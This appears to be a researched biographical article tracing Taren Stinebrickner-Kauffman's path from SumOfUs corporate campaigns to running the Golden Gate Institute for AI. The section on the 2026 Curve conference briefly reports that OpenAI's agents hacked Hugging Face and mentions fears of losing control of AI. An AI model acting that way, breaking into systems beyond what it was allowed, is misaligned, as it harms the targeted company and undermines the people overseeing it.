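# Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman's move from progressive campaigning into AI strategy work

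## Campaigning before AI: SumOfUs and how it worked

Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman is an Australian-American campaigner who founded SumOfUs (now Ekō), an organisation that mobilises the public to put pressure on companies. She later moved into artificial intelligence, first as founder of AI Impact Lab, a consultancy for nonprofits, and then as chief executive of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a new think tank. Consumer Reports' board member profile, *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*, lists both roles. The consultancy deals with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, which produces content on request. The institute does AI strategy work, which means studying how society should prepare for and steer powerful AI, rather than building AI or helping organisations use it.

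She came to campaigning through mathematics and polling. According to DePauw University's *Crain Lecture Series Welcomes Pollster Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman, November 28* (2006), she earned a mathematics degree from Duke University in 2004. As an undergraduate, she studied how electoral maps change when officials count prisoners as residents of the district where they are held. She found that the practice shifted electoral weight from cities, minority communities and Democrats to white, Republican-leaning rural voters, and her research led to a 30,000-word law journal article. She was deputy field director for Lois Murphy's congressional campaign in 2004. By late 2006 she was an analyst at the Mellman Group, a polling firm, where she did research for Democratic candidates and for environmental and education campaigns.

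Stinebrickner-Kauffman then moved into online organising. A speaker's biography from Personal Democracy Forum lists Avaaz, which runs petitions worldwide, GetUp, its Australian counterpart, and the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Bridge Partners' *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman* adds the Alliance for Climate Protection and MoveOn. MoveOn matters most for what followed, since Brookings begins its history of online campaigning there. A couple started it in 1998 as an email group of people who wanted Congress to censure President Clinton rather than impeach him, and it grew to some eight million members.

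SumOfUs used that model to target companies. It launched in late 2011 with seed funding from New Media Ventures, a fund for progressive start-ups, as Christie George recalled in *Announcing NMV's New President, Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*. In a farewell letter to members, which Pressenza published, Stinebrickner-Kauffman wrote that she founded it because corporations had too much power over people's lives and it was time for ordinary people to stand up to them. She ran the organisation for five years, and wrote about her departure only that it was time for "different challenges". Hannah Lownsbrough succeeded her in November 2016, and the organisation took the name Ekō in 2023.

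She wrote in her letter that more than 10 million people had taken action with SumOfUs, while George puts its membership at 5 million. George's figure is probably out of date, since SumOfUs had reached 5 million by 2014.

### How a SumOfUs campaign ran

A corporate campaign is an organised effort to change a company's conduct through petitions, publicity, shareholder action or boycotts. SumOfUs worked from the premise that the biggest corporations "rely on ordinary people to keep them in business", as its self-description in Common Dreams' *SumofUs* puts it. People buy from companies, work for them and invest in them, so they can withhold their money or labour. SumOfUs registered as a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby officials and work with trade unions. SumOfUs' *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this a key part of challenging corporate power.

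SumOfUs began a campaign by choosing a target, which was often not the organisation whose behaviour had caused offence. An update that SumOfUs (2012) sent to members nine months after launch gives several examples. Staff wanted to weaken the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings corporate lobbyists together with state legislators, so they and the group ColorOfChange targeted its corporate members one at a time. Johnson & Johnson left in June 2012, and by August there had been 38 departures in total. When a private boarding school refused to admit a boy with HIV, SumOfUs petitioned the chocolate company Hershey, which had a seat on the school's board. In both cases, the companies targeted had brands to protect and some leverage over the body that SumOfUs wanted to influence.

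SumOfUs then tested its campaigns. The update gives a total of 753 emails in nine months, including "campaign tests". In groups of this kind, a test usually means sending draft appeals to a small sample of the list, comparing how many people open and sign each one, and dropping the drafts that do poorly. SumOfUs took the idea partly from software companies, which release a basic version of a product to see whether anyone wants it. In a profile on StackShare, the staff described themselves as combining the best of advocacy groups and tech start-ups. They also watched for a weakness of the method, which can fill a list with people who sign once and never come back. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jackie Mahendra and Michael Silberman singled out SumOfUs for tracking "members returning for action" each month and quarter, when many groups reported only the size of their lists.

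SumOfUs used petitions both to make demands of companies and to collect email addresses. It emailed only people who had already taken an action on its website, so each popular petition enlarged the audience for the next one. Nine months in, SumOfUs had seven staff and 772,707 subscribers.

Some of those subscribers then gave money, and small gifts paid for most of SumOfUs's work. Around August 2012, SumOfUs asked members to help a Texas farmer, Julia Trigg, fight the seizure of her land for the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Over 2,000 people gave nearly $50,000, enough for her to hire another lawyer. By 2016, according to SumOfUs' *Our Funding*, the organisation was receiving 286,484 contributions a year at an average of $14, or about $4 million in total. It refused money from companies and governments but accepted foundation grants. Its tax filing for 2016 also lists $631,515 from one anonymous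 donor.

If a company ignored the petition, the staff made the same demand where it would be more awkward for the company. In a campaign over the treatment of tomato pickers, hundreds of members phoned the headquarters of the restaurant chain Chipotle, and members held nearly two dozen rallies in a single day. Donations paid for a parody video about PepsiCo's palm oil that, by Stinebrickner-Kauffman's account, drew over 20 million views. PepsiCo brought out a new policy, but she thought it still had a "huge loophole" because it left out the company's producer in Indonesia. Campaigners also went to the annual general meeting of the chemical company Bayer to protest against pesticides that harm bees. After Stinebrickner-Kauffman had left, SumOfUs campaigned against the airline WestJet, which faced criticism for failing to investigate sexual assault. SumOfUs met executives, handed leaflets to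 passengers, organised a letter from shareholders and frequent flyers, and then asked questions in front of investors at the annual meeting. WestJet agreed to an external audit of its policies.

### The campaign over Apple's suppliers

In January 2012 the New York Times reported on harsh conditions in the Chinese factories that assembled Apple's products. The World's (2017) account of those weeks quotes an email in which Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, called any suggestion that the company did not care "patently false and offensive to us". Within days SumOfUs launched a petition, quoted in Benton Institute's *Petition calls for “ethical” iPhone 5*, asking Apple to "overhaul the way its suppliers treat their workers" before the iPhone 5 came out, so Apple's own release schedule set the deadline.

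In a statement carried by GoodElectronics, SumOfUs said it chose Apple because it was the richest company in the world, with a gross profit margin above 45 per cent in its latest quarter, and had a centralised supply chain. A former executive had told the Times that suppliers would change everything at once if Apple insisted. Apple could therefore afford the change and enforce it, and other electronics firms might follow. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Petition calls for “ethical” iPhone 5* mentions more specific requests for independent audits of the factories and the same protections for workers in Asia as in the United States. It also mentions an estimate that paying Chinese workers American wages would add $65 to the price of each phone.

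The petition gathered about 35,000 signatures in under 24 hours, against a target of 50,000, according to Softpedia's *People are convinced Apple could do more to ensure worker safety* (2012). Softpedia also reported Stinebrickner-Kauffman's argument as a customer: she loved her iPhone, "but I don't love having to support sweatshops". She told the BBC that a few extra dollars in costs would be a small matter compared with the trouble Apple would face if it lost "its lustre with ethical consumers".

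In the short run, Apple had more to fear from bad publicity than from lost sales. SumOfUs reported that at least 20,000 of the signers owned iPhones, and Nonprofit Quarterly asked whether they would pay more for a phone made under better conditions, or give theirs up. Signing the petition committed them to neither. The campaigners did go on to generate bad publicity. ABC News' *Apple Targeted in DC Rally Over Ethical Manufacturing* (2012) reported that protesters took roughly 250,000 signatures to the Apple store in Washington on a Thursday in February, in one of six such protests around the world. Most of those names did not come from SumOfUs, whose own count, given a little later in Circuits Assembly, was 78,000, less than a third of the total. Mark Shields, a Washington consultant and Apple user, had started a separate petition on Change.org after hearing a radio report about the factories.

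By then the argument had shifted to who should inspect the factories. Apple had joined the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body, which had begun a visit to Foxconn, Apple's main assembler. Stinebrickner-Kauffman objected that the association was "funded and controlled by the same companies it is supposed to be monitoring", and that it outsourced most inspections to commercial firms with every incentive to report that factories had no problems.

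The inspectors found serious problems, and in the August update SumOfUs cited their findings as confirmation of "what we already knew". The monitor she distrusted had produced evidence for her side, though this does not settle her general point about who pays the monitor.

In the same update SumOfUs took credit for "getting Apple to acknowledge its problems and pledge to fix them". The dates support only part of this claim. Apple had joined the association before the petition began, so the petition cannot have caused that. The Foxconn inspection came after the petition began, but it also followed the Times articles and took place during Shields's larger petition, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. SumOfUs reported modest reforms at the factories and a good deal of backsliding. It said two research groups had found over the summer that many workers were doing unpaid overtime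 and earning less than before, and that Foxconn was still breaking overtime law. By the campaigners' own account, Apple had not done what they asked a month before the iPhone 5 went on sale. The staff put up a website to track Apple's promises.

### Her view of change, and the case against online petitions

Stinebrickner-Kauffman's language about companies was combative. Her farewell letter puts "people over profit" and ends by urging members to keep fighting. SumOfUs's demands were milder, and it nearly always asked companies to do the same business under better rules. InfluenceWatch, itself critical of the organisation, has collected complaints from critics on opposing sides. The anti-capitalist blog Wrong Kind of Green objected that SumOfUs propped up corporations by making them more respectable. David Zaruk, a former risk communications specialist for the EU, called its campaigning on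 pesticides anti-science.

Stinebrickner-Kauffman set out a broader theory in a keynote at the Progress 2015 conference. According to the Commons Library's summary, her main claim was that technology drives social change and is also changing how it happens. Her leading example was the 1965 march in Selma, Alabama. Police violence against Black Americans was not new, but this time people across the country saw it in photographs and on film in their living rooms. Many travelled to Selma, and the marches that followed forced President Johnson to act. She saw the same thing happening with Black Lives Matter, now that most Americans carried a video camera. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci drew nearly the opposite lesson from the civil rights movement. Her *Online social change* (2014) compares it with recent protests in Turkey, Ukraine and Hong Kong, and argues that online movements grow easily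 but often do not last, and that the older, slower way of organising had a benefit they lack. The images may well have brought people to Selma, but those people also needed an organisation there to join.

Tufekci's point is close to the standard complaint about online petitions, that signing takes so little effort that a signature means little. The best data come from *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014), which used complete donation and recruitment records for 1.2 million members of the Save Darfur Facebook group. The vast majority gave no money and recruited no one. Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, made the complaint in moral terms. In remarks quoted in Huck's *Sum of Us*, he said that real activism also means going in person to make demands, which takes courage.

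SumOfUs's own figures fit the Darfur pattern. The 2,000 people who paid for Julia Trigg's lawyer came from a list of more than 770,000, and the 2016 total works out at fewer than three gifts for every hundred people in a community of ten million. But the model didn't need most members to do much, because a small fraction of a very large list could pay for a lawyer or a video while the rest added signatures to the petition. Staff members told Huck that they tried to get people to go beyond clicking, by attending meetings and writing to politicians, and that the money did most good with small local groups. The target also matters. A Facebook group about Darfur had nobody to petition who could simply stop the killing, whereas Bank of America's executives could drop a planned $5 monthly fee on debit cards, and did so in 2011 after a Change.org petition (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2014).

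It is harder to establish how much credit SumOfUs deserves. Nonprofit Quarterly asked how many of the changes that followed Change.org petitions were caused by them, and the question applies equally to SumOfUs. The number of signatures is a poor guide. The success at the Hershey school came with around 20,000 signatures, but there was also a lawsuit and a boycott. Over 60,000 people wrote to a Hyatt hotel manager about a worker the hotel had refused to rehire, without success. More than 100,000 signed a petition against IKEA's logging in Russia, and the company replied that they were mistaken. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farm workers' group, had campaigned for 64 weeks to get the grocery chain Trader Joe's to sign an agreement on tomato pickers' conditions when SumOfUs joined in, and the company signed three weeks later. SumOfUs printed those two numbers together in its list of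 achievements. The added pressure may have been decisive, or SumOfUs may have joined when the long campaign was already near its end.

In a 13-minute talk on evaluation, which the Commons Library also hosts, Stinebrickner-Kauffman told other campaigners that they knew nothing about their own organisations' impact and suggested how they might find out more.

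## The move into AI: advising nonprofits, then joining a new institute

Stinebrickner-Kauffman left SumOfUs about six years before AI Impact Lab started. She spent much of those six years with New Media Ventures, the fund that had given SumOfUs its seed money.

### From running campaigns to funding them

New Media Ventures is part venture fund and part angel network, whose members invest their own money in young organisations. According to Bridge Partners' *Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman Appointed as President of New Media Ventures (NMV)* (2020), it backs entrepreneurs and activists who are building movements or getting more people involved in civic life. It prefers technology start-ups that can earn revenue and whose political effect will outlast a single election. Tides' *New Media Ventures Education Fund* reports that the fund has invested $10 million in 60 start-ups since 2010, an average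 of about $167,000 each. It also credits the fund with having "catalyzed" more than $50 million from later investors, though some of them might have invested anyway.

She first worked there in 2017 as entrepreneur-in-residence, a role in which an experienced founder advises the organisations a fund supports. George, her predecessor as president, wrote that she helped Swing Left, which sends volunteers and donations to close electoral races, and the Latino organising group Mijente as they grew. She later became a senior product manager at Change.org, the petition site that had hosted Mark Shields's appeal to Apple. In 2019 she sat on the committee that assessed applicants for New Media Ventures funding.

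She became president in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic was spreading. Her job was to raise money and decide where it should go. In the announcement, she said she took the job because the pandemic could "destabilize our democracy, derail movements for change", and funders had a responsibility to prevent that. She prioritized voting rights and local media. Neither George nor Bridge Partners mentioned AI when they announced her appointment.

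She stepped down from the fund in 2022, almost certainly before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year.

### AI Impact Lab

Stinebrickner-Kauffman probably set up the consultancy in 2023. Its website gives no founding date, but its account of how the business began involves ChatGPT, and the text credits Claude, a chatbot that Anthropic released in March 2023, as co-author.

Its customers were nonprofits and "mission-driven companies", the kind of organisation she had spent her career running and funding. AI Impact Lab offered them four services:

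- **Landscape analysis:** a study of how AI might affect the client's field and how competitors might use it.
- **Impact assessments:** an estimate of how much AI could add to the client's efficiency and results. In AI policy the same phrase usually means a study of the harm a system might do to people.
- **Tool recommendations:** advice on which AI products suited the client's needs.
- **Workshops and coaching:** training for staff in using them.

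The website also served as a sample of the work. Midjourney, an image generator, made the pictures, and another program produced Stinebrickner-Kauffman's headshot. An offer to show readers how to use such tools appeared beside each image.

On its home page, AI Impact Lab said chatbots were becoming "indispensable business tools" and quoted commentators on how AI would change people's work. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, advised people to try automating their own jobs, hand over the parts they hated and build on what AI could not do. Tufekci, the critic of online movements, thought the right response to such technologies was to work out how to use them "for the betterment of humanity". In an endorsement, Ben Wikler, then chair of the Wisconsin Democratic Party, predicted that the consultancy could "revolutionize" how mission-driven organisations work.

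While writing a novel, Stinebrickner-Kauffman tried ChatGPT and similar tools to get past writer's block. She saw that the tools could transform mission-driven work, but that small, overstretched teams would struggle to keep up with such a fast-changing field. She started the consultancy to help them.

This is the most specific explanation available of why she took up AI work, but it is marketing copy written in the third person, and its text is labelled "co-authored by Claude". The details about the novel and the writer's block presumably came from her, but the general language about AI's "huge potential" may be hers or the chatbot's. Either way, the reason given is that AI is useful, and the story doesn't mention the dangers of AI or how governments should respond to it.

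### Joining the Golden Gate Institute

She then moved from helping organisations use AI to working on how society should handle it. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, introduced the new institute in his newsletter, Second Thoughts, in an essay titled *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*. The essay probably dates from April 2025 or soon after, since it presents two items from that month as fresh news.

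Accounts of who founded the institute differ slightly. Newman called Rachel Weinberg "my co-founder" and then wrote that he was "equally delighted to be joined by" Stinebrickner-Kauffman. Weinberg had founded and run The Curve, an AI conference held the previous November. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), a directory entry added that May, lists all three as founders. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* describes the three as the institute's "founding team". These accounts are compatible if Newman and Weinberg had agreed to start the institute and Stinebrickner-Kauffman then joined them before they announced it. She became its chief executive, while Newman is chairman and president and Weinberg is director of events.

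Newman introduced her to readers as someone who had worked "at the intersection of technology and social impact" throughout her career. He mentioned the venture fund and the AI consultancy, but not SumOfUs.

There is no readily available explanation in her own words of why she gave up the consultancy to make this second move. The closest thing is an unsigned profile line on the newsletter's website, evidently hers, which begins "Helping society navigate the AI transition" and describes her as "formerly founder of AI Impact Lab".

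Newman's essay gives only his own reasons. He wrote that he spent a large part of every day following AI and still could not make sense of it. One well-qualified group had just published a scenario in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived in as little as three years. Two equally qualified researchers had just argued on a podcast that even human-level AI was 30 years away. Newman could not see how the two forecasts related to each other, and he feared that politicians and business leaders would make bad decisions while experts talked past one another. He thanked Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Weinberg as "my collaborators in writing this post", so she contributed to the essay and probably agreed with its argument, but Newman's frustration may not have been her motive for joining.

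Her earlier work does suggest a possible link. AI Impact Lab began from the observation that small teams couldn't keep up with AI, and Newman complained that nobody could. In her landscape analyses, she was already following AI developments and explaining them to people outside the field. One of the four topics the Golden Gate Institute for AI lists is also close to the consultancy's business: how to help people adopt beneficial uses of AI. The other three are the speed of AI progress, its economic effects and its consequences for democracy, which go well beyond what she had been selling to nonprofits.

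## Work at the Golden Gate Institute and the place of campaigning experience in it

Stinebrickner-Kauffman runs the Golden Gate Institute for AI with Newman. In April 2026 Newman still introduced her to newsletter readers as its chief executive. In late August the institute still listed her in its founding team, without giving anyone's title, so she very probably kept the post into the autumn.

In October 2025 the institute had a staff of four, a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and a plan to grow to more than ten people by the end of 2026, according to Silbergeld's job advertisement *COO, Golden Gate Institute for AI*. The new chief operating officer would report to Stinebrickner-Kauffman and take over daily operations so that she and Newman could concentrate on research, fundraising and outside relations.

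In his launch essay in Second Thoughts, Newman partly blamed the experts' contradictory advice on "bubbles" of people who share a viewpoint and a field. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI, companies, safety researchers, security experts, civil society groups, policymakers and academics "work in parallel", with few chances to talk candidly. Newman thought the confusion was already causing "unnecessary fights and bad decisions".

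The institute holds meetings on its four topics, which range from the speed of AI progress to the spread of beneficial uses. The staff pick a subject, bring together people who know it from different perspectives, read about it beforehand, and guide the discussion towards a goal. They publish the results whenever they can. One early discussion led to a post on the human activities that AI systems were still bad at.

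Much of the publishing happens in the newsletter Second Thoughts, which had more than 5,000 subscribers by October 2025. Newman promised readers that it would never be first with the news. He wanted to wait for reactions to a development, then work out what they had in common and which deeper questions divided them.

### The Curve

The institute's largest convening is The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley. Weinberg ran the first one in November 2024, before the institute existed, and 220 people came, according to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025). Sessions covered forecasts of AI progress, cyberattacks, economic benefits and national security. Attendees who praised it mostly said they had learned how other people thought. Dave Kasten, an AI policy consultant, said he now understood in much more detail the views of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and of Daniel Kokotajlo,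 a former OpenAI employee who expects superintelligence soon. Another participant, Nathan Young, published a list of things he had changed his mind about. Newman selected these testimonials to promote the next conference, so they come from people who enjoyed the first.

The second conference ran from October 3 to 5, 2025. The organisers had planned for 250 people and got about 350, according to *What I Saw Around The Curve*, a guest post for the newsletter by Eli Pariser, a former head of MoveOn, where Stinebrickner-Kauffman had also worked. In one session he described, Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that society will absorb slowly, discussed points of agreement with AI 2027's lead author. That scenario puts superintelligence only a few years away. Both men thought that the coding tasks AI could complete alone might quadruple in size within a year, and both expected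 a long delay between progress in a laboratory and use in the wider world. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The session partly answered Newman's complaint about clashing forecasts, because it showed that much of the gap came from one question.

For the third conference, from October 2 to 4, 2026, the Golden Gate Institute for AI again chose who could attend, looking for a mix of views, expertise and "spheres of influence". Individual tickets cost $450 to $1,200, with discounts for people who couldn't pay. The organisers encouraged participants to skip sessions to talk to one another, and most talks were followed by office hours with the speaker. Some sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which listeners may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

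A few hundred people came, and the mood had darkened. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, found the gathering friendly on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one laboratory leader said the incident had substantially increased his concern that the companies would lose control. Several speakers said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent AI systems become, according to a story in the technology newsletter Platformer, summarised in *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026). The speakers gave little detail, but a limit might mean restricting the use of advanced models in AI research, capping their computing power or the number of copies that can run, or barring companies from releasing models above a certain level of ability.

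This is a notable thing for people at such a gathering to say. Anonymity probably helped them say it, but it also means nobody can hold them to it. Their agreement does not represent expert opinion as a whole, because the institute looks for participants who already expect AI to transform society. Attendees report new acquaintances and changed minds, but it is much harder to trace a law or a company's decision back to the conference.

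### Her own statements on AI

In her best-documented appearance at The Curve, in 2025, Stinebrickner-Kauffman interviewed Joe Allen, a writer aligned with the right-wing populist Steve Bannon. Allen opposes surveillance, most AI, and transhumanism (the idea that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits), and he argues partly from an apocalyptic form of Christianity. Pariser called the interview the most packed session of the conference. He thought Allen appealed to people partly because he spoke in moral and spiritual terms, which few others there did. Allen was listed as a speaker again in 2026.

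Stinebrickner-Kauffman's own opinions on AI policy are harder to establish, because the interview shows that she thought him worth hearing, not whether she agreed with him. Newman told readers that she and Weinberg would also write for the newsletter. The closest thing to a policy statement with her name attached is Newman's launch essay in Second Thoughts, which she helped write. According to the essay, AI could revolutionise health care and give every child a personal tutor "if we don't cripple it with unnecessary restrictions". It could also disrupt labour markets, unleash bioterrorism and make surveillance states far more powerful, dangers absent from her account of starting AI Impact Lab. The essay also criticises the failure to adopt basic transparency measures. This suggests a preference for light regulation and more disclosure, but Newman wrote the essay in the first person, and she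 may not share every opinion in it.

Her work also touches on an argument about whether progressives take AI seriously. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, wrote that the left had "completely abdicated their role in this discussion" of humanity's long-term future. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the same case at length and blames left-wing writers who dismiss chatbots as autocomplete. Stinebrickner-Kauffman advised nonprofits on using AI, and her institute now brings union leaders together with the people who build it. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, among the earlier participants. Stinebrickner-Kauffman presumably wants progressives to engage with AI, but this work doesn't show whether she shares Achiam's view of how badly they have done so far.

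### Convening compared with campaigning

The institute tries to bring together a few hundred well-chosen people, whereas SumOfUs sought as many as possible. According to Silbergeld, the institute keeps a database of about 2,000 contacts in the AI world. It reaches a wider audience mainly through the newsletter, which is also aimed largely at decision-makers.

SumOfUs campaigned against companies and refused corporate money, whereas the Golden Gate Institute for AI hosts company staff at The Curve and sells sponsorships of the conference. The 2026 speakers included Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Noam Brown of OpenAI and Google DeepMind's head of policy. The institute promises sponsors the chance to meet laboratory executives, officials and investors.

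SumOfUs petitions always contained a demand, but the institute avoids making any. When it published *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht's guest essay on the cooperation that The Curve might make possible, it stated in an introductory note that it was not endorsing specific policy proposals. SumOfUs was also legally free to lobby, whereas the institute operates under the legal umbrella of another nonprofit, Social Good Fund, and plans to become an independent 501(c)(3), a form that allows public education but tightly limits political work.

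The two methods also need different measures of success. A corporate campaign has a fairly clear test, since the company either does what the campaigners asked or doesn't, even if it is hard to say why. In its job advertisement, the institute instead cited more than 350 important people at the conference, the newsletter's subscribers, partnerships, and press coverage as evidence of "traction". These measure reach, and Stinebrickner-Kauffman's old criticism of campaigners who didn't know their own impact would apply equally to a think tank that counted only attendees. A better test might be whether people from opposing camps can describe each other's views more accurately a few months later, or whether more of them can locate their disagreement as precisely as Kapoor and his opponent did.

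The institute itself connects the two kinds of work once, in its advertisement, where it credits its founders with experience of "turning ideas into products, companies, and movements". Newman spent his career in software, so the movements are presumably Stinebrickner-Kauffman's, though the advertisement doesn't name SumOfUs. Any closer link is inference. SumOfUs chose targets such as Hershey for their influence over someone else, and The Curve selects guests partly for their influence, but most conference organisers would do the same.

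The presence of campaigners at The Curve is more suggestive of her influence. The 2026 speakers included representatives of the parents' group Parents RISE!, the youth campaign Design It For Us, the Service Employees International Union and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, where Stinebrickner-Kauffman used to work. Tufekci, the critic of online movements, was also on the list. A career in progressive organising would have given Stinebrickner-Kauffman contacts in these circles that few people in AI have. But Weinberg created the conference and a separate director now runs it, so the guest list can't simply be credited to Stinebrickner-Kauffman.

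### Organisers who kept campaigning

Other progressive organisers kept mobilising people after they moved into AI. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March, became executive director of Humans in Control on August 10, 2026. Vael Gates had founded the organisation that January and handed it over because Warnow had much more experience of building a grassroots movement.

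Humans in Control (2026) announced a plan centred on the 2028 presidential election. Volunteers in early primary states will ask candidates from both parties what they would do about AI. The organisation wants the winner to take executive action on AI safeguards in early 2029. Its long-term goal is an international agreement that bans developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

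Its structure is also a response to the weakness Tufekci saw in online movements. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams, so that members build lasting relationships. Staff acknowledged that willingness to take part was not enough, and that it was too early to tell whether volunteers would stay, accept responsibility and keep teams going without close direction. They also said the plan could fail if in-person organising grew too slowly for 2028, or if people cared about job losses and child safety but did not want to organise around loss of control.

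Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix took a more openly partisan approach. They lead the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) backed by technology workers and unions. Thomas said at its launch that "people still do have the power to stop this autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector. Blavity reported that the alliance had raised about $5 million and hoped to raise at least $15 million more, while Leading the Future, a rival group that favours the AI industry, had raised over $100 million.

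The Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 supporting Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who was running for Congress on AI regulation and whom Leading the Future had criticised. Thomas and Hunt-Hendrix were trying to help one side win, while Stinebrickner-Kauffman's institute had invited people from both sides to The Curve in 2026. The speaker list included Bores and Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helps fund Leading the Future.

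### Public pressure or private trust

The argument for mobilising is that AI safety advocates have tried private discussion and it hasn't worked. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of talks between researchers, executives and policymakers that left out the public, while industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled the gap. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued there that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised groups of voters would shape the result. He warned that if the AI safety movement stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out".

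Part of this argument could have come from SumOfUs. According to Transformer, customers, workers, investors and voters have the most power over large corporations, and John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business". Corporate campaigns follow the same logic, and Stinebrickner-Kauffman spent five years acting on it. AI campaigners also face the old problem of getting enough people to take part. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, although polls showed widespread hostility to AI.

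Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who has written for Second Thoughts and spoken at The Curve, opposes building a popular movement around AI safety. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns would drop the extinction risks that ought to be at its centre. Transformer cites a poll that gives his fear some support, in which those risks came last among the public's worries about AI. Leicht also thinks that safety advocates' main assets are expert credibility and broad, vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He admits that insiders have a serious problem communicating with everyone else, and offers no solution.

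Clark praised The Curve for letting people with very different worldviews "talk until they identify surprising areas of overlap". An executive will probably say less in a private session if the host might launch a petition against the company the following month, which is a separate reason to keep a convenor out of campaigning. A host who doesn't campaign can hope to hear things like the off-the-record talk of limiting AI's intelligence. But someone outside the room still has to turn an anonymous remark into a rule, and companies under no pressure have less reason to accept one.

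The disagreement depends partly on what is in short supply. Humans in Control identifies political will as the main bottleneck, while Newman started from confusion among the experts. Events in 2026 gave both views some support. More than 1,300 employees and leaders at the top AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. That so many insiders asked for government action suggests that a lack of political will is a large part of the problem. But the technical and governance tools they asked for still had to be developed, and a friend at a major laboratory told Pariser that the companies had plans for controlling AI for the next 14 months but "nobody has a reasonable plan after that". Voters can push a government to act, but they can't work out how one country would verify that another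 was keeping an agreement. Humans in Control itself lists policy development, technical work on verification and diplomacy among the things its organising can't replace.

Stinebrickner-Kauffman's campaigning past could be a handicap as well as a source of contacts. Executives might be wary of someone who used to organise protests against companies, and conservatives of someone who did research for Democratic candidates. This may be why the institute calls itself nonpartisan and says so little about SumOfUs when it introduces her, though neither she nor Newman has given that reason. Her past hasn't kept people away, as the speakers announced for 2026 included a White House adviser on AI and senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
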